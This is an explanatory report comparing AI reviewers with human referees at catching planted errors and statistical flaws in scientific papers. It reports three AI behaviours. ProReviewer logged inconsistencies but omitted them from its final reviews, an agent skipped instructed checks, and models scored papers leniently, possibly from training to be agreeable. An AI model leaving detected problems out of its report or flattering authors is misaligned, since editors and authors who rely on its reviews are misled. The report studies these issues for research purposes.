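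| Papers and model | One sentence | 471 words | 5,946 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics, Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 (1.0) | 52.5 (19.3) | 53.3 (5.2) |
| Astrophysics, GPT-5.5 | 60.5 (8.7) | 68.9 (17.1) | 61.3 (3.4) |
| Astrophysics, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 (7.0) | 20.9 (27.3) | 37.3 (5.6) |
| Machine learning, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.9 (5.9) | 65.9 (10.9) | 72.2 (11.5) |
| Machine learning, GPT-5.5 | 63.9 (9.2) | 76.1 (21.4) | 81.1 (13.0) |
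| Machine learning, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1 (3.5) | 48.9 (21.4) | 51.1 (22.7) |

On astrophysics papers, the long prompt helped the weaker models most. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 36.7% to 53.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 11.9% to 37.3%, but GPT-5.5 barely changed, from 60.5% to 61.3%. With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 already caught 80% of the numerical errors and 74% of the mathematical ones. Half the errors it missed were citation errors, which often require reading the cited paper. On machine-learning papers, all three models improved significantly, and GPT-5.5 gained 17 points.

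Naming the kinds of error accounted for most of the gain in several cases. On astrophysics papers, Claude scored 52.5% with the short, 471-word checklist and 53.3% with the long one. But with the short checklist, 17% to 27% of the complaints about clean astrophysics papers were false, compared with 1% to 9% for the neutral prompt. The long checklist lowered that share to 3% to 6%. Telling the models how to check, as well as what to check, seems to have removed many of the false complaints. The results on machine-learning papers support this less well, since the two checklists produced similar shares of false complaints there.

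A checklist may also make models miss more of the other problems. On the astrophysics papers, the 471-word prompt lowered Gemini's detection of general errors from 26.7% to 11.1% and Claude's from 48.8% to 44.4%. Each rate is based on about 45 errors, so these figures are quite uncertain.

Zubeldia and colleagues wrote the long prompt for their own review system, Skepthical, and its instructions cover the same four categories as the planted errors. So an editor who doesn't know which errors a manuscript contains would probably gain less from a checklist. None of the four categories specifically covers low power, undisclosed flexibility or clustered p-values.

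### False complaints as a share of what?

The bracketed percentages are the share of a model's complaints that were false, which is different from the false-alarm rate in the invented example. A model that made one complaint about the 15 clean papers and got it wrong would score 100%. A model that made 200 complaints, 10 of them false, would score 5% but give authors ten times as many false complaints to deal with.

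The percentage of complaints that are false can mislead. For GPT-5.5 on the clean machine-learning papers, it rose from 9.2% with the neutral prompt to 13.0% with the long one, even though the number of false complaints fell from 12 to 9. The percentage rose because total complaints fell proportionally more, from 131 to 69. GPT-5.5's detection rate also rose by 17 points, so a lower threshold for complaining can't explain the result. With the long prompt, the model seems to have made more specific checks in place of general remarks.

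Deciding which complaints are false is the weakest part of the study. Three language models judged whether each review had caught a planted error, and the correlations between their verdicts were about 0.9. The correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.58 when the models judged whether a general complaint about a clean paper was false. The lower agreement is understandable, because the models had no answer key for these complaints as they did for the planted errors. One of the researchers checked the detection verdicts for a single paper by hand and agreed with 127 of 132, but nobody checked the verdicts on false complaints this way.

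Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. The study classified 30% of them as false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general complaints. It used Skepthical's own mathematics module to do this, so some of the classifications could be wrong.

### Prompts that make the model run code

Zubeldia and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, a coding agent. With the one-sentence prompt, the agent caught 28.8% of the errors in astrophysics papers, compared with 36.7% for a single call to the same model. The agent had Python available, but it only read the paper and replied.

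With the long prompt, the agent wrote and ran 21 multi-line Python scripts on the astrophysics papers and caught 61.0% of the errors. Detection improved most for mathematical and numerical errors, and the share of numerical errors caught rose from 42.2% to 91.1%. A single call with the same prompt caught 79.1% of the numerical errors, so running code added 12 percentage points. The share of false complaints fell from 7.4% to 3.5%. Running code made no significant difference on machine-learning papers, which contain fewer equations to check.

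The numerical errors resemble inconsistent statistics. In one paper, the abstract gave a sample of about 290,000 galaxies and the altered text gave 29,000. In another, the stated speedup was 200-fold, from 13 hours to 6 minutes, but 13 hours divided by 200 is about 4 minutes. The neutral prompt did not prevent the model from doing this division. A reviewer that recalculates p-values only when told to would show the same pattern, which is a good reason to include the instruction to recalculate in every prompt.

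A model may not follow the instructions it is given. The long prompt also encouraged the agent to use a program for symbolic mathematics, but the agent never used one. It also never downloaded a cited paper, although it had access to them. Skepthical makes such steps compulsory. For example, it accepts a numerical claim for checking only if two models extract it independently and a third reads the same number in the quoted passage. Ordinary code then does the arithmetic.

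Skepthical caught 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 76.7% in machine-learning papers, which is not significantly different from GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt (68.9% and 76.1%). But only 2.8% and 4.0% of Skepthical's complaints about clean papers were false, compared with 17.1% and 21.4% for GPT-5.5. This suggests Skepthical is better at telling real errors from false ones. The comparison is biased in its favour, though, because the tool that judges complaints about mathematics also generates many of Skepthical's. Skepthical also uses models from three companies and makes many more calls.

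### Did the model know all along?

When a prompt improves discrimination, the model evidently had an ability that it didn't use in its neutral review. For the galaxy counts and the running times, the neutral review left out a comparison or a calculation. For low power and undisclosed flexibility, the model may have learned to treat these flaws as normal.

Language models learn largely by predicting existing text, including scientific papers. In many fields, papers with 20 people per group present that sample size as unremarkable, and few papers list the outcomes their authors chose not to report. A model asked for a referee report may write what referees usually write, leaving out the flaws they usually let through. No published study appears to have tested whether this explains why models leave out statistical flaws, but three lines of evidence are relevant.

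Models know a fair amount of statistics when asked directly. *Classifying 25 Misinterpretations of Statistical Tests* tested six model configurations on 25 false statements about statistical tests, and they rejected most of the statements. They did much better when they judged the statements one at a time, and some then made no mistakes. So if a model misses an obvious misuse of a p-value, ignorance is unlikely to be the reason. The test can't measure false alarms, because every statement was false.

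The models' explanations were worse than their verdicts. Even when a model correctly rejected a statement, it often added a new fallacy, such as a ritual reliance on significance thresholds or too much confidence in interval estimates. These habits are common in published research, which fits the idea that models learn bad norms along with good rules. A directed prompt could therefore get a model to raise the right problem but explain it badly to the authors.

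### Errors that reached the log but not the review

*ProReviewer* provides more direct evidence of a gap between what a system detects and what it reports. Fang, Feng and Gurevych built this reviewer on a small, 8-billion-parameter model. The reviewer reads a paper section by section, logs claims, questions and notes, and marks each claim as supported, weak or invalid. Every strength or weakness in the final review must cite entries in the log.

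In the planted-error test described earlier, the system's final reviews mentioned 27% of the errors. Fang and colleagues then examined 50 missed errors of each of three types. For 44% of the missed errors in papers' conclusions, the inconsistency appeared in the system's log. If those 50 cases are typical, the system detected about 59% of the errors in conclusions but reported only 27%.

In one example, the system marked a claim as weak in the log because the conclusion overstated the results, but its review listed only missing baselines and limited ablations (tests that remove part of a system to see how much it contributes). Reviewers at machine-learning conferences often ask for both, so the system seems to have learned a norm about what belongs in a review. Training could have reinforced this norm, because Fang and colleagues rewarded the system for matching human reviewers' scores and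 for technical depth, but not for catching errors.

Unreported log entries explain the other misses less well. When the planted error was a changed result, the system had failed to compare the number with the relevant table or figure in about half the cases. Among changed findings, the hardest to catch were those that reversed cause and effect. Telling the system to "report every inconsistency in your log" would help only with errors it had already logged.

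Such a prompt could also raise the false-alarm rate. Fang and colleagues audited 172 log entries cited in reviews and found that 12.8% misrepresented the manuscript, sometimes because the system had read a number from the wrong row of a table. They did not measure how often the system marks a sound claim as weak in the log. If this is common, leaving some entries out of the review may be a reasonable way to limit false complaints.

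### Reviewers trained on human reviews

If models learn from referees which flaws to ignore, training a model on more referee reports might make it worse at finding those flaws. Models trained this way do score very badly. In the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, OpenReviewer-8B, which was trained on about 79,000 reviews from two machine-learning conferences, caught 1.1% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 1.7% of those in machine-learning papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the weakest of the general models, caught about 11% or 12% when given a one-sentence instruction.

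OpenReviewer-8B is a much smaller model, which could explain the whole difference. Fang and colleagues trained several reviewers from the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same conference data, which partly controls for size. CycleReviewer and DeepReview, which learned only by imitating examples, caught 2% and 5% of the planted errors. ReviewRL, which also received rewards for the quality of its reviews, caught 17%, and ProReviewer caught 27%.

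A small model can therefore do much better than 2%, and imitation alone seems to be a poor way to train a model to find errors. But this doesn't show that human reviews taught the models to overlook errors, because neither study reports the same small model's detection rate before training, which may already have been close to zero.

The scores that Alharbi collected are also some evidence against the idea that models simply copy referees. Human reviewers gave the clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10, while the two language models were far more lenient, giving every group of papers between 7.0 and 8.1. A general reluctance to criticise, perhaps from training to be agreeable, would also lead a model to miss flaws under a neutral prompt.

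### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations predict different results when the same model reviews flawed and sound copies of the same papers.

| If the directed prompt mainly… | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | A further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| lowers the threshold | rises | rises, with d′ unchanged | Naming an unrelated flaw helps almost as much |
| prompts a skipped check | rises | stays about the same or falls | New calculations appear in the logs |
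| replaces a lax norm | rises mainly if the prompt states a stricter standard | depends on the standard | The neutral review varies with the field's customs |

To tell whether a prompt improves detection or only changes the model's threshold for reporting a flaw, testers could ask the model to rate the evidence for the flaw from 0 to 100 rather than give a yes or no. They could then compare how well the ratings separate flawed from sound papers under each prompt, across all cutoffs. A prompt naming an unrelated flaw would be a useful control. If telling the model to check citations also made it report more sample-size problems, some of the gain from "check the sample size" would come from the model criticising more in general.

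To test whether a model has learned a norm about power, testers could ask it to calculate the power of a study with 20 people per group to detect d = 0.5, which is 34%, and to judge whether the sample is adequate for the paper's claim. A model that calculates 34% and still calls the sample adequate can do the arithmetic but applies a lax standard. Testers could also present the same numbers as a psychology experiment and as a clinical trial, with the same plausible effect size stated in both. If the model objected only to the trial, different customs in the two fields would be a likely reason.

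Researchers can test directly whether a freely downloadable model holds information that its answers don't use. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, on models' internal activity and compared them with the models' own answers. The probes distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, with some of the statements containing a negation. But several models gave poor answers before the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

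A similar probe could test whether a model's internal activity separates underpowered from adequately powered papers when its review does not mention statistical power. The probe might detect only sample size, so the test papers would need to include small studies of large effects and large studies of tiny ones. Laubrock guarded against a similar problem by comparing the probes with classifiers that used only the words in the text.

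The strongest test of learned norms would be to train two copies of a model on the same papers, one with reviews that overlook low power and the other with reviews that correctly object to it, and then give both a neutral prompt. This may not take much data. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI writing to a model's training, which made it better at telling the two apart in newspaper articles and textbook summaries. On chat messages, the same training made the model tend to mistake one for the other, so a test of trained reviewers should include manuscripts from fields outside their training data.

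## How do model reviewers compare with human referees?

Model reviewers wouldn't have to catch many errors to match human referees. In the best-known experiment, referees found about three of the nine serious errors planted in each paper. Readers who looked for contradictory numbers in a published trial found fewer than one in twenty of them. It is much less clear whether model reviewers would do better on the same manuscripts. The largest comparison asked people which reviews they thought were better, but didn't count the errors the models and the humans caught.

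### Nine errors in each of three papers

The *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) ran the best-known experiment on its own reviewers. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) took three published reports of randomised trials about ways of organising clinical work, removed the authors' names, and put nine major and five minor errors into each. Of the 1,256 reviewers they assessed, 609 agreed to take part. The reviewers knew the papers were part of a study, had three weeks for each and were unpaid. Two researchers who didn't know which group a reviewer was in counted the errors identified in each review, and their counts agreed closely.

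In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. They caught biased randomisation most often. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection spotted it, but fewer than 40% of the others did. The researchers warn editors not to assume that reviewers will find most major errors, especially errors about the context of a study.

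Individual referees varied widely around these averages. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. If every referee had the same, independent 29% chance of finding each error, the standard deviation would be about 1.4. Some referees must therefore have been much better than others, or tried harder.

Journals usually send a manuscript to more than one referee. Three referees who each detect 29% of the errors would together find about 64% of them (1 − 0.71³) if their detections were independent. The real figure would be lower, because referees tend to notice the same errors.

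The experiment may have underestimated what referees can do. Some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper, and the topics were outside many reviewers' expertise. Some reviewers also searched the literature and found the original articles. Some of them assumed that a published paper must be good, while others realised that someone had tampered with it and looked harder. Recognising a paper can therefore affect tests of human referees as well as tests of models, which may have seen the paper in their training data.

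Referees also scrutinise null results more closely than positive ones. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), summarises a trial in which 210 reviewers read one of two versions of a report that differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers detected more errors in the no-difference version and rated the methods of the positive version more highly. This bias matters for the four statistical flaws because p-hacked papers and underpowered studies that reach publication usually report positive results.

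### Contradictory numbers in a published trial

Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, tested how well people detect errors similar to inconsistent statistics. They asked 260 readers in seven countries to examine the tables and figures of a published study of stem cells for heart failure. The study contained 39 discrepancies, none of them planted, in which two statements or results could not both be true.

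For example, the study reported that 18.1% of its 200 control patients had a certain type of lesion. Each patient is 0.5% of that group, so the share could be 18.0% or 18.5%, but not 18.1%. In another case, the control group's average oxygen uptake went from 1,546 to 1,539 millilitres a minute, a change of −7, but the table gave the change as −29.3.

On average, the readers found 4.7% of the discrepancies, and 62% of readers found none. Half were medical students, who did worse than the rest, but the median among the others was also zero. Readers who had published research and spent at least the median time on the task (20 minutes) found only 11.5%. None of the 260 readers noticed that the paper implied that a patient had a negative score on a heart-failure severity scale, which is impossible.

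The scoring was generous, since a reader who pointed out several discrepancies of one type in a table got credit for all of that type in the table. People, like models, may not carry out a check they are asked to do. The instructions, like a directed prompt, told readers to look for discrepancies and where to look, but only 30% later described checking both of the paper's first two tables for them. Many had instead read the results for possible conclusions or compared the two groups of patients.

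A high score from a current model on this paper would be hard to interpret, because Cole and colleagues published the full list of problems online and the model may have been trained on that list.

### Training referees

The BMJ experiment was also a randomised trial of reviewer training. After the first paper, one group attended a one-day workshop, another received a self-taught package, and a control group got neither. Schroter and colleagues sent the second paper two to three months later and the third about six months after the training.

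| Group | Major errors found in paper 2 (of 9) | Major errors found in paper 3 (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found about one more error than the control group. On the third, the gaps were smaller and no longer significant after adjusting for reviewers' starting scores and for multiple comparisons. The trained reviewers' averages rose slightly, but the control group's rose more, perhaps because of practice or because the third paper's errors were easier to find.

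Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. For the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group did so, compared with 76% of the control group. Every paper in the experiment deserved rejection, and without clean copies for comparison, the trial can't show whether trained reviewers had become better at recognising bad papers or just more inclined to reject.

Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, found ten studies of training for journal and grant reviewers and concluded that training may slightly improve their ability to detect errors. Emails reminding referees to check the items on a reporting checklist probably make little or no difference to how completely authors report their work.

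### What a checklist adds

In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019), Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues gave 119 junior researchers a tool that required an answer for every item, which made it harder to ignore than a reminder. None of the researchers had reviewed a randomised trial before. After online training, each had up to 30 minutes to assess one manuscript with the tool. The items covered eight parts of the CONSORT checklist for trials and whether the main outcome in the manuscript matched the one in the trial registry.

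This study has the most relevant human figures for undisclosed flexibility, because an unreported change of main outcome is one form of it. The comparison group was the journals' own referees, who had already reviewed the same manuscripts in the usual way. The researchers counted a problem as found if any referee had raised it. Pairs of experienced reviewers supplied the correct answers.

| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
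|---|---|---|---|
| Switched main outcome, journal referees | 11% | 2% | 0.8 |
| Switched main outcome, novices with the tool | 61% | 23% | 1.0 |
| Incomplete reporting, journal referees | 20% | 23% | −0.1 |
| Incomplete reporting, novices with the tool | 86% | 39% | 1.4 |

The d′ column, calculated here from the published rates, measures how well each group told flawed manuscripts from sound ones. The novices found more than five times as many switched outcomes as the referees did, but were hardly better at telling switched outcomes from unswitched ones. If 30 of 100 trials had switched outcomes, 53% of the novices' complaints would be right, compared with 70% of the referees'. The figures are uncertain because the 95% interval for the referees' detection rate runs from 3% to 26%.

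The tool made a clearer difference in detecting incomplete reporting. Referees were about as likely to complain about a properly reported item as about an incomplete one, so their complaints barely indicated which items were incomplete. This may be partly because they used a different standard. The experienced reviewers counted an item as incomplete only if the gap would hinder a later review of the evidence, whereas a referee can ask for more detail about anything.

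The study did not randomly assign people to the two methods, and the journal referees had to judge a whole paper, while the novices only had to answer nine questions. Still, it shows that a tool that prompts people to look for omissions can help novices find ones that several experts missed. A model that works through the same questions might find them too, but it would need access to the registry to detect a switched outcome.

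### What a statistical reviewer adds

Some journals send papers to a statistician as well as to subject experts. *Statistical reviewers improve reporting in biomedical articles* describes a randomised trial of this practice at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica* in 2004 and 2005. Some papers got an additional statistical reviewer. Separately, the journal suggested reporting guidelines to the reviewers of some papers. The main outcome was how much each paper's quality improved.

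*Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* found that adding a statistical reviewer improved the final papers, but suggesting guidelines had no significant effect. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't ask reviewers to return the completed checklists, so they don't know whether anyone used them properly. The trial was also fairly small. The planned sample of 100 papers gives about 80% power to detect an effect of d = 0.55 but only about 32% for d = 0.3, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the guidelines.

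The same journal later tested stricter reviews, in which a senior statistician checked papers against a reporting checklist. The 2011 trial randomised 92 manuscripts (*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*). According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, extra reviews based on guidelines might improve papers slightly, but the evidence is inconclusive.

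It is also uncertain whether statistical training makes an ordinary referee better. The editorial *Peer Review in PLoS Medicine* (2007) describes two studies that disagree. One, at a general medical journal, found that training in epidemiology or statistics was the only predictor of good reviews. The other, *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007), covered 2,856 reviews by 306 people at a specialty journal and did not find this effect. Those reviews were rated by editors, who may rate a polite, well-organised report highly even if it overlooks a wrong p-value.

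These studies give good reason to think that a specialist helps, but none of them measured how many statistical flaws the statisticians caught, so there is no detection rate to compare with a model's.

### When people and models review the same papers

Papers at the AAAI-26 conference received both AI and human reviews, so the two can be compared there. Biswas and colleagues surveyed authors, reviewers and the senior committee members who oversee decisions, and received 5,834 responses. In each response, the participant rated one review on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

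Survey respondents rated the AI reviews higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors (by 0.67 points), raising points they had not considered (by 0.61) and thoroughness (by 0.48). They rated the AI reviews worse for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38) and for containing technical errors of their own (by 0.22). These are big differences in opinion, but the survey didn't check whether the errors identified in either kind of review were real, so a confident false alarm could raise a review's score for finding errors if the respondent believed it.

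Respondents also knew which reviews came from the AI, and they chose whether to reply. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. Authors may judge all reviews more harshly, which would lower the average for human reviews. That can't fully explain the gap, which was larger among authors than among other respondents. But authors may also resent the human reviews more, since the AI reviews carried no score or recommendation.

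Biswas and colleagues planted errors in papers from the previous year's conference, producing 783 altered versions. Their system caught 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt. The pilot also collected human opinions of the reviews, but no human reviewers took part in the planted-error test, so there is no human detection rate to compare with the AI's.

Some studies compare people and models directly on narrower tasks. In the study of sample sizes in 1,020 abstracts, models did better than individual human reviewers when finding the sample size required adding up the groups. But extracting the sample size is only a small part of judging whether a study is underpowered.

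*LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes an exercise in which Brodeur and colleagues compared how well human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led teams replicated social science research. Replication differs from refereeing because it involves running analyses instead of judging a manuscript. But the same three-way comparison would suit a study of peer review, since most editors will want to know what a model adds to a referee's work as well as which is better alone.

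### Agreement is not accuracy

Many studies measure how much a model's comments overlap with those of human referees. This is easier than planting errors in manuscripts, since it needs only existing papers and their reviews, but it can't show which comments are correct. Suppose a paper has ten flaws, the referees find three, and a model finds six of the other seven. The overlap is zero, although the model found twice as many flaws. Another model that only repeated the referees' three points would have perfect overlap but give the editor nothing new.

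The comparison by Miao and colleagues has the same problem. Nobody had planted a known flaw in the analyses, so either side could be wrong in each of the 12 disagreements between the AI reviewer and the human majority. Measuring agreement is most useful as a warning, because if people who know a subject reject most of a model's comments, someone should find out why before relying on the model.

### Why 71 of 100 and three of nine don't compare

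Litvak's best result was 71 of 100 planted errors detected, while the BMJ reviewers detected three of nine. The two tests have little in common except that both used planted errors, so these results don't show that models are more than twice as good as human referees.

| | Litvak | Schroter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Ten psychology papers | Three trials of ways to organise clinical work |
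| Errors per paper | Ten | Nine major, five minor |
| The figure usually quoted | The best of eleven runs | The average reviewer |
| Comments | 51 per paper in the best run | As many as the referee chose to write |
| Who matched comments to errors | A language model, with a few spot checks | Two people, unaware of the reviewer's group |

Part of the gap comes from comparing the best model with the average person. Litvak's best run reached 71 of 100, but the average of the eleven runs was 54. The best person can also be far above the average. In Cole and colleagues' study, one reader found 26 of the 39 discrepancies, while the average was fewer than two.

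The number of comments matters at least as much. Reviewer3, which wrote the fewest (about 12 per paper), caught 30 of the 100 errors, almost exactly the BMJ reviewers' rate. This comparison isn't valid either, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on the system and the number of comments it writes.

It isn't clear which set of errors was harder to find. Litvak replaced his first set because it was too easy for models. The BMJ errors were serious enough that every paper deserved rejection, which should have made them easier to notice, but a referee who stopped after finding two or three could still correctly advise the editor to reject the paper. The BMJ trial is also more than twenty years old, and today's referees may be better or worse.

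### Do people and models miss the same flaws?

Model reviewers and human referees both seem to miss omissions. The seven errors that no system caught in Litvak's test were all deletions, and the journal referees in Chauvin and colleagues' study raised only 20% of the incompletely reported items. If this pattern is general, adding a model to a panel of referees would do little to catch undisclosed flexibility unless the model had a checklist.

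A model would probably add most to a human review by checking for contradictory numbers. People rarely do this, even when asked, while a model paired with code can recalculate every number it reads correctly.

The AAAI-26 reviewers and committee members thought AI and human reviews were complementary. Of those who responded, 47% agreed that the AI review found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 21% disagreed. But 49% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed. Authors were less convinced of the AI review's value. Only 34% agreed that it raised important points the human reviews omitted, and 38% disagreed. These are impressions of whole reviews and don't show which flaws either side missed.

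Comparing model reviewers with human referees properly requires recording whether the referee, the model, both or neither found each flaw, because the number they find together depends heavily on how much their findings overlap. Suppose a referee finds 30% of the flaws and a model finds 60%. Together they find 90% if they never find the same flaw, 72% if their successes are independent, and only 60% if the model finds everything the referee does. In the last case, the referee adds nothing to detection, although an editor might still need one to judge whether the model's criticisms are right.

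### A fair comparison

Referees and models should read the same manuscripts, with the same access to trial registries, preregistrations and supplementary files. Each manuscript needs a clean copy and at least one flawed copy, and no referee should see both. The papers should be in the referees' own field and new enough that the models haven't trained on them. Journals could recruit the referees through their usual channels, since people who volunteer for a study may not be typical referees.

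Referees and models should have the same limit on comments, such as the ten ranked guesses that Xi and colleagues allowed each model. The instructions should ask both to keep looking after finding a fatal flaw. Half the referees and half the model runs should get a neutral instruction, and the rest should get one that names the flaw. Otherwise the test might compare a model following a checklist with a person given only a general request for a review.

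The same human judges should score every comment without knowing who wrote it. Because people can often recognise a chatbot's style, an editor could first rewrite all the comments in a plain, uniform style, without making vague ones more specific. The judges should also decide whether comments about anything other than the planted flaw are correct, to give a false-alarm rate for both models and human referees.

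Other conditions can influence human referees and should stay the same throughout the comparison. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* includes a 1998 trial by Godlee that varied whether reviewers signed their reports and whether they knew who the authors were. A comparison with models could keep both authors and reviewers anonymous. Testers could also use the design EASE describes, giving some reviewers a version with a positive result and others a version with no difference. A model that found the same flaws in both versions would have an advantage over people that a single detection rate wouldn't reveal.

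The comparison should include both individual reviewers and panels. An editor who normally uses three referees needs to know how three people compare with one model, three runs of that model, and two people plus a model. These comparisons can't be worked out from averages alone, so the testers should publish whether each reviewer found each flaw.

Collecting the human reviews would take the most effort. If referees caught a flaw 30% of the time and a model caught it 50% of the time, detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 93 human reviews and 93 model reviews of manuscripts containing the flaw. With one flaw per manuscript, testing all four flaws would take about 370 human reviews, plus as many again on clean copies to measure false alarms. That is a lot to ask of volunteers, but the BMJ experiment collected more than 400 reviews for each of its three papers.
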